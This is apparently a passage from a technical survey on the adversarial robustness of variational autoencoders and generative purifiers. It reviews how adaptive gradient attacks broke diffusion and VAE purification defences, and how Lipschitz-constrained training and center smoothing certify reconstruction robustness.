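This matters for HMC because its theory describes the exact posterior, while the defence runs a finite chain. An attack designed for the exact posterior might fail against the finite chain, and the chain might have weaknesses that the exact posterior doesn't, so the attacker has to include the actual procedure in the attack.

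### VAEs as purifiers

In *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, Luo and Pfister (2018) passed each image through a VAE and classified the reconstruction. For large photographs, they reconstructed small patches and reassembled them. They assumed the attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the VAE, and they attacked with the fast gradient sign method and a ten-step version of it.

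The table shows accuracy under the one-step attack. The size of the change is its L2 length divided by that of the image:

| Dataset | Size of change | No defence | JPEG compression | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.119 | 92.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| MNIST | 0.257 | 40.8% | 50.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 49.6% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.118 | 10.5% | 32.3% | 34.7% |

On MNIST the VAE did much better than JPEG compression, but on CIFAR-10 its advantage was small. Luo and Pfister argued that the VAE's randomness makes the defence harder to attack, by analogy with games in which both players benefit from unpredictable strategies. Their attacker ignores the VAE, so they didn't test this. They also lowered the weight of the KL term to get sharper pictures, which made the codes less random. An attacker who knew about the VAE could differentiate through it as in training.

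*Adversarial Defense Through High Frequency Loss Variational Autoencoder Decoder and Bayesian Update* (He and Singhal, 2021) tested three purifiers with attacks on the whole defence. They were Defense-GAN, an earlier purifier called Defense-VAE that trains the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions, and a new purifier in which a random selection from twelve classifiers votes on the reconstruction. All three became less accurate when the attacker used the whole defence. On Fashion-MNIST, the paper's own purifier remained about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two.

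Their test has the same weakness as Meng and Chen's. They made each adversarial input using the VAE and one of the twelve classifiers, then tested whether it also fooled a vote among other classifiers. Carlini and Wagner's method would instead add up the losses for all twelve, and the advantage of voting might then shrink considerably.

### Sampling in the space of images

An energy-based model assigns each image an energy $E(x)$, which is low for probable images. To purify an image with such a model, the defender repeats a Langevin step:

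$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \eta\, \epsilon_k$$

Each step moves the image downhill in energy and adds fresh noise $\epsilon_k$. An HMC step that consists of a single short move does the same, except that HMC also applies an acceptance test. Kuzina and colleagues used this single-move setting for faces.

However, the two chains use the attacked image differently. The pixel-space chain only starts from it. If that chain ran long enough, it would end at some probable picture unrelated to the input and lose the label, so the defender has to stop it early. The HMC defence includes the attacked image in its energy at every step, so running the chain longer need not erase the digit, but the attacker still influences the result however long it runs.

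Hill and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 images with an energy-based model. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) lists this defense's accuracy as 84.12% on clean images and 54.90% under BPDA with EOT at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Yoon and colleagues replaced the energy model with a network that directly estimates which direction makes an image more probable, and reported 69.71% accuracy at the same radius.

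In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked Yoon's defence with EOT and the defence's own gradient, reducing accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later got 33.48%. Since BPDA produced only half of the drop in accuracy on this defence, the 54.90% for the energy-based model may also be much too high.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which first adds noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

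$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and a classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attack but leave the main content of the picture intact. In a setting that Lee and Kim often used, with 100 noising steps, the noise has a variance $1-\alpha$ of about 0.105, and so a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1 usual for diffusion models. An attack radius of 8/255 allows a change of at most 0.063 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as strong.

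Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. They also proved that, under an assumption about the model, the distance between the purified image and the clean one is with high probability at most the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound is never smaller than the length of the attack, so it doesn't show that purification removes any of the attack. Support for the defence has to come from experiments, as it does for HMC at practical radii.

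Those experiments need a gradient, but ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. They reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack up to 5.44 percentage points higher than with adversarial training.

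This was a serious adaptive test by the field's standards. Earlier purifiers had been tested only against black-box attacks or attacks using approximate gradients. But the adjoint gradient is exact only if the numerical solver's errors are very small.

### How the figures fell

Lee and Kim avoided the adjoint method by attacking a shorter version of the defence. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation through the shorter process fits in memory. They computed gradients on this process and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Their attack used 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random draws per step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. When a defence was small enough, they differentiated through the whole process instead.

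These are the results at an L-infinity radius of 8/255:

| Defence | Gradient in the earlier attack | Accuracy | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| DISCO, not a diffusion model | BPDA | 47.18% | 0% |
| Lee and Kim's own purifier | BPDA | 88.40% | 55.82% |

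DiffPure's measured accuracy also depended on the choice of attack. With direct gradients, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack, which was designed for models without randomness, and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. The gap was much smaller at an L2 radius of 0.5, where accuracy was 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT.

*DiffAttack* (2023) tests DiffPure separately on the same dataset and at the same L-infinity radius. Its attack reduced accuracy to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% under the adjoint method. The lower figure is almost the same as in Lee and Kim's test. In Lee and Kim's comparison, a strong adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure, which had appeared more robust than adversarial training, was about 19 points less accurate.

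*ADBM* also found the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient. It describes an attack that computes the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This takes extra time but avoids the errors introduced by the adjoint method or by shortening the process.

GDMP's results are particularly relevant to HMC. GDMP preserves an image's content by guiding the denoising to keep the output similar to the attacked image. One kind of guidance, based on structural similarity, raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75%. Under BPDA, the guided and unguided versions seemed equally robust, at about 75%. Under direct gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and only 6.88% with it, because the guidance preserved the attack as well as the image's content.

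The HMC defence has a similar term in its energy, which favours codes whose decoded picture fits the attacked image. A VAE's short code limits how much of an attack the decoder can reproduce, so the effect may be weaker, but an attacker can still try to exploit that term directly.

Purification can harm a classifier that is already robust. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network that kept 69.03% accuracy on its own. Accuracy fell to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and to 52.97% with 200.

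### What randomness contributes

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes instead that diffusion purifiers depend on randomness to evade the directions in which an attack would be effective. When the attacker knew every random draw the defence would make, the purifiers showed little ability to remove the adversarial change.

The randomness still gives some protection, because a real attacker usually can't predict the draws. Averaging over 20 draws still left DiffPure with 47% accuracy, whereas averaging had been much more successful against earlier random defences, such as resizing and padding. But the randomness also means that a defender can't cite high accuracy as evidence that the generative model restores the original image.

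*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found something similar by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. The purifiers mostly smoothed or redirected the changes and only rarely restored the clean response. The paper also explains that BPDA does so badly here because diffusion purifiers, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, substantially alter even clean images, so using the identity in place of the purifier gives the wrong gradient.

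Randomness also makes accuracy under attack harder to measure. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a nine-step diffusion purifier, starting from 64 images that the defence classified correctly, and estimates worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 iterations of PGD. But the purifier's output varies so much that the classifier sometimes mislabels an image without any attack, so part of that drop may be chance. Testing each finished adversarial input and its clean original on many new random draws would separate the attack's effect from chance.

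In the same experiments, PGD took two days on two data-centre GPUs, or about 96 GPU-hours. Another attack, which needed a network trained on examples of the purifier's inputs and outputs, took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Some recent attacks don't use the usual norms to limit changes to the input. *TARO* (2026) tested an attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and measures their size by perceptual similarity. Under this attack, the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0%. This can't be compared directly with the 47% at a radius of 8/255, because the two attacks allow different changes. Low-frequency changes would be worth trying on VAEs, whose decoders reproduce broad shapes better than fine detail.

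The weaker attacks are still in use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) relies on BPDA with EOT because differentiating through the sampler takes too much computation. Given how image purifiers fared against stronger attacks, such results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can compute that gradient.

Transformations that take little compute are not a safe alternative. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examined defences for software agents that read web pages as images. When the attacker knew the transformation, accuracy on 60 pages fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

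### What extra computation buys

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure at test time. Some purify the input and others adjust the classifier. One of the researchers, Taylan Cemgil, had earlier worked on the smooth encoders and the AVAE. The table shows seven of the defences on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The last column is the accuracy of the classifier without the defence:

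| Defence | Running time | Claimed | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
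| Shi and colleagues | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers had overestimated their defence's robustness. Four of the defences made a robust classifier slightly worse, and Croce and colleagues concluded that none improved significantly on defences that do nothing special at test time. Only Yoon's defence made its own classifier much more robust, but it needs 176 times the computation and is still far less robust than adversarial training, which adds nothing to the running time.

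SODEF's original test ran AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and passed the resulting images to the defence. This was a mistake because AutoAttack returns the original image if it can't find an adversarial one, so most of the images were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead used an attack that pushes every image as far towards misclassification as it can, accuracy in this test fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

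HMC belongs to the same class of defences. It also needs a lot of computation, since it makes 10,000 moves for each MNIST image and every move requires a gradient from the decoder. Its advantage over most of the nine is that it clearly improved reconstructions under a fixed attack. It is unknown whether using a comparable amount of computation for training would have achieved more.

### From purifiers to VAEs

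The HMC defense most resembles purification when a classifier uses the VAE's latent code. HMC cleans the code, the classifier labels it, and the attacker only has to change the label.

Attacking a VAE's reconstructions is harder than attacking a classifier protected by a purifier. A purifier can remove most of an attack and still fail, because tiny changes can fool the classifier behind it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.30 was enough on average to fool the undefended classifier. If an attack has length 0.60 and the purifier removes half of it, the remaining 0.30 may still change the label, but nobody would notice it in a reconstructed photograph. To succeed against a VAE, an attack has to change the output visibly, and usually by much more than it changes the input.

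The APE-GAN result shows that an attack can make a change grow as it passes through a generative model, but only by a factor of about 1.35. That attack was designed to change the label rather than distort the picture, so it doesn't show how much distortion was possible. The large drops in accuracy for purifiers are therefore poor predictors of what would happen to a VAE's reconstructions, though they are much better evidence of how easily a weak attack can mislead the person running it.

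For that reason, the methods are more likely to carry over than the numbers. For every purifier in Lee and Kim's comparison, direct gradients found attacks that BPDA missed, and the identity function approximates a long HMC chain just as poorly. An attacker could compute gradients on a shorter chain, such as 100 HMC steps on MNIST instead of 500, and test the resulting attack on the full chain.

Checkpointing would deal with the memory problem for the full chain. On MNIST, an attacker who stores every hundredth state and recomputes the moves between them as needed has to hold about 200 states at a time instead of 10,000. This requires roughly one extra forward run.

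Neither technique guarantees a useful gradient. A diffusion purifier with fewer steps still removes the same total noise, whereas a shorter HMC chain may stop before it reaches the region where the full chain ends. Exact gradients through 10,000 random moves may also vary so much that averaging over 20 draws is not enough, though the attacker can use many more draws if the VAE is small.

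## Mathematical guarantees for VAEs

When an attack fails, even one with exact gradients, a better attack may still exist. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given radius can do more than a given amount of damage. It covers every attack within that radius, including those designed with knowledge of the defence. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, write that such guarantees hold "regardless of improvements in attack strategies".

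Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack ruins a reconstruction with a change of length 2, and a certificate covers all changes shorter than 0.2. The shortest change that ruins the reconstruction then has a length between 0.2 and 2. Stronger attacks and tighter proofs can narrow this range. *LiST* (2026) describes the same relation for classifiers, whose true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

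The total-correlation penalty, the smooth encoders and the AVAE came without proofs of robustness. Adaptive attacks had already broken classifier defences that lacked such proofs, and in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) suspected that VAE defences might be just as weak.

### Robustness without a label

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same. Reconstructions need a different criterion, because they vary a little with almost any change to the image and with each randomly sampled code. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) pointed out that a guarantee over all possible codes would be meaningless, since extreme codes can decode to garbage. It proposed guarantees that hold with high probability over the codes.

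Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, turned this idea into a measure of robustness to attack. A VAE is $r$-robust to a change in an image if its reconstruction of the changed image is more likely than not to fall within a tolerance $r$, in L2 distance, of its reconstruction from the clean image's mean code. The margin $R^r(x)$ is the radius within which the VAE is $r$-robust to every change to the image $x$.

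They derived a lower bound on the margin:

$$R^r(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J_\mu\|_F} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the encoder's smallest standard deviation across the code's coordinates, and $p_r$ is the probability that a clean image's reconstruction falls within $r$. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J_\mu$, the matrix of derivatives of the code's means.

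The proof makes no assumption about the decoder, so it has to cover the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the codes that decode within $r$ from those that don't, and the attacker moves the mean straight towards it along the coordinate with the least noise. If 90% of the codes decode within $r$, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker has to move the mean by 0.128 before half of the reconstructions fall outside $r$. If $\|J_\mu\|_F$ is 2, the attacker has to change the image by at least about 0.064 to do this.

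The theorem's guarantee is only approximate because the last step of the proof treats the encoder as linear. For piecewise-linear networks, this is exact within the linear region around the image, but the theorem doesn't give the size of that region. The proof also assumes that the attack changes the code's mean but not its spread. Camuto and colleagues checked this by attacking 25 images per model on three datasets, and found that most of the damage came through the mean. But relying on this check makes the guarantee depend on the attacks they used. The assumption holds exactly if the encoder's spread is fixed at a constant.

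### Encoder noise and β

According to the bound, a noisier encoder gives a larger margin, up to a point. Camuto and colleagues trained models with a constant of up to 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation, and the margins they estimated by attack grew with the constant. They did not vary the derivatives in the same way, because penalising them made the model generate worse images. Too much noise shrinks the margin, and none is left once clean reconstructions land outside $r$ half the time.

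Raising $\beta$ makes the encoder noisier. Camuto and colleagues proved that the best encoder distribution for a β-VAE is

$$q(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\, p(x \mid z)^{1/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the image has less influence and the distribution widens towards the prior. They also expected a larger $\beta$ to shrink the encoder's derivatives, and on MNIST they measured wider distributions, smaller derivatives and larger margins. (Some captions in their appendix state that the derivatives grow with $\beta$. This contradicts the main text and would work against the margin.)

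In the one-pixel VAE used earlier to examine the HMC theorem, the gain can reverse. With $r = 0.2$ and the decoder unchanged, the bound gives a margin of 0.17 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.10 for $\beta = 4$. At $\beta = 10$ there is no margin, because the encoder's noise alone puts slightly more than half of the reconstructions outside $r$. Raising the tolerance $r$ to 0.5 gives a margin of 0.43 at $\beta = 10$. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on how much scatter in the reconstructions one accepts, which may be one reason why Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising $\beta$.

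### Limiting how far a VAE can stretch a change

Camuto and colleagues could assess a VAE only after training it, so Barrett and colleagues wanted to choose the guarantee first and then train a VAE to meet it, which they did by limiting Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant $M$ if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $M$. The proof needs no linear approximation because this limit holds everywhere, unlike a derivative at one image.

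They also let the user choose the required probability $\epsilon$ instead of fixing it at one half, and they compare two random reconstructions, one of the clean image and one of the attacked image. Let $a$ be the decoder's constant and $b$ that of the encoder's mean, and let the encoder's standard deviations be a fixed vector $\sigma$. The argument for a change $\delta$ has three steps:

1. The squared distance between a code for the clean image and one for the attacked image is on average at most $b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2$.
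2. The decoder stretches distances by at most $a$, so the reconstructions are within $r$ of each other whenever the codes are within $r/a$.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the squared distance reaches $(r/a)^2$ is at most its average divided by $(r/a)^2$.

Requiring that probability to be at most $1-\epsilon$ and solving for the length of the change gives the certified radius:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

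Barrett and colleagues derive a second radius from the tail of a chi-squared distribution and use whichever is larger. The result holds for every possible image and can be calculated before training starts. It is slightly looser than necessary, since the constant 4 could be replaced by 2 when the noise is fixed.

(For encoders whose noise varies with the image, the printed formula has $\|\sigma\|$ where the proof has $\|\sigma\|^2$. As long as $\|\sigma\|$ is below 1, the misprint only makes the certified radius too small.)

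Barrett and colleagues enforced the limits layer by layer. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so in a three-layer network with a limit of 5, each layer may stretch distances by at most the cube root of 5, or about 1.71. During training, Björck orthonormalisation repeatedly adjusts each weight matrix until it no longer stretches distances, and the network then multiplies the layer's output by 1.71. For the activation function, they mostly used GroupSort, which only sorts the numbers within small groups. The usual activation functions would also satisfy the limit, but they shrink some signals and so restrict what the network can learn.

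This design should also make the model easier to attack properly. GRILL was built to get around singular values close to zero, and the orthonormalised matrices have none. However, the sigmoid at the end of the decoder can still shrink the gradient.

### Certified radii and what they cost

Barrett and colleagues tested small, fully connected VAEs with ten-number codes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They set $r$ to 8 and the probability to one half, and plotted the certified radii against margins estimated by attack. The radii below follow from their theorem for $r = 8$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, with the same constant for encoder and decoder:

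| Lipschitz constant | Certified L2 radius, probability 50% | Certified L2 radius, probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A tolerance of $r = 8$ is generous, because switching 64 pixels of an MNIST image from black to white changes it by an L2 distance of 8, and that is more than enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. With a constant of 5 and a probability of one half, lowering $r$ to 2 reduces the certified radius to 0.04, and at $r = 1$ the theorem gives no guarantee.

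A guarantee that holds with 50% probability lets an attack succeed half of the time, and an attacker who can submit the same image five times might then succeed at least once with a probability of up to 97%.

The margins Barrett and colleagues estimated by attack were larger than the certified radii in every case, as the theorem implies. They ran the attack from several random starts and counted the model as broken if any succeeded, as classifier tests normally do. By this estimate, the constrained VAEs were on average more robust than a standard VAE. In one example, a constrained VAE's reconstructions held up under an attack of length 3, more than ten times the largest radius in the table.

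They describe the bounds as relatively loose and suspect this is unavoidable. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two general reasons why certificates of this type can be loose. The true Lipschitz constant may be smaller than the calculated one, and the constant describes the worst stretching anywhere near an image, which an attacker may not be able to exploit. Both problems shrink if training controls the constant, as it does here.

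A small Lipschitz constant makes reconstructions worse. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Below that range the reconstructions were too poor, and above it the models were about as vulnerable as standard VAEs. The constrained models also spread their codes far beyond the prior, because a decoder that stretches distances by at most 5 needs codes at least 2 apart to produce images 10 apart. Codes drawn from the prior then often fall in regions where the decoder had no training data, and the model generates poor images from them. Giving the KL term more weight, as in a β-VAE, reduced this problem.

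### From L2 to L-infinity

The certificates and most of the early attacks on reconstructions limit the L2 norm of a change, whereas Kuzina and colleagues limited its L-infinity norm. The two limits are hard to compare because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large L2 norm.

Suppose an encoder's mean stretches distances by at most 5 and the decoder stretches them by at most 2, which is below the useful range. A change of L2 length 0.1 then moves the code's mean by at most 0.5 and the reconstruction from that mean by at most 1. If an attacker instead changes each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, the change has L2 length $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, and the bound on the reconstruction becomes $2.8 \times 5 \times 2 = 28$. This is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, so the bound does not rule out any reconstruction.

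The largest certified radius in the table, 0.22, covers L-infinity changes of up to $0.22/28$, or about 0.008 per pixel. The experiments on the HMC defence used radii of 0.1 and 0.2, at least twelve times as large. The certificates don't cover those radii, so attacks are still the only evidence about robustness there.

### Certificates for any model with image outputs

Barrett and colleagues have to build the limits into the network, but Kumar and Goldstein's method needs no access to a model's internals. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. An attacker has to move about half of the noisy outputs to move this central output far.

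The certificate for an attack of L2 length $\ell$ depends on how widely the outputs scatter under added noise with standard deviation $s$. Apart from small corrections for sampling error, it uses the radius $R$ around the central output that contains a share $\Phi(\ell/s)$ of the outputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attack can then move the output by at most $3R$, with 99% confidence in Kumar and Goldstein's setting. For an attack half as long as $s$, the required share is 69%, so if 69% of the outputs lie within 2 of the centre, the attack can move the output by at most 6.

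This doesn't solve the problem with L-infinity attacks. For the attack of length 2.8 and noise with $s = 0.5$, the radius would have to contain all but about one in 100 million outputs, and correcting for sampling error would require more than $10^{16}$ noisy copies. With $s = 1.4$, the required share drops to 98%, but noise of that size is larger than the difference between black and white.

Other work certifies different parts of an autoencoder:

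- *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) bounds an MNIST VAE's reconstruction error when its latent code changes within an L-infinity radius. Each check takes up to seven hours on one graphics processor.
- *Uncertainty Quantification of Autoencoder-based Koopman Operator* (2023) uses a decoder's Lipschitz constant to limit reconstruction errors in a model of a physical system's motion.
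- *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) certifies labels that a classifier assigns to learned representations. At a radius of 0.1, its certified accuracy is 56.8%, compared with 39.6% for an earlier method.

Like the earlier work of Barrett and colleagues, *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) aims to train VAEs that come with a certificate.

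### Small distances and added components

An attack can do serious damage while changing the reconstruction by only a small L2 distance. For example, erasing a bright spot of five by five pixels from a reconstructed medical scan by lowering each pixel by 0.5 changes the reconstruction by only 2.5, well within a tolerance of 8. Kumar and Goldstein mention attacks that made image-reconstruction models miss tumours. Their method can use other measures of difference, including perceptual ones, if they at least roughly satisfy the triangle inequality, but someone still has to choose a measure that reflects the damage that matters.

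A certificate on a VAE's reconstruction distance also does not show that a model using the VAE's output is robust. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) constructs an autoencoder that reproduces clean and attacked images almost perfectly, followed by a classifier whose loss under attack can still be arbitrarily large. A VAE that returns the same grey blur for every image would have a perfect certificate even though its reconstructions are useless.

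A Lipschitz certificate also stops applying if the defender adds a component, such as HMC, between the encoder and the decoder. HMC's acceptance test can make the latent code jump, so the encoder's Lipschitz constant no longer limits how far the code moves. The theorem behind the HMC defence gives no figure for any practical radius.

Kumar and Goldstein's method could in principle cover a VAE with HMC, because it treats the whole system as a single function. However, it would have to run the sampler on every noisy copy of an image. Kuzina and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per MNIST image for 500 HMC steps, so 10,000 copies would take more than eight minutes per image. The certificate would apply to the smoothed system, not to the HMC defence on its own.
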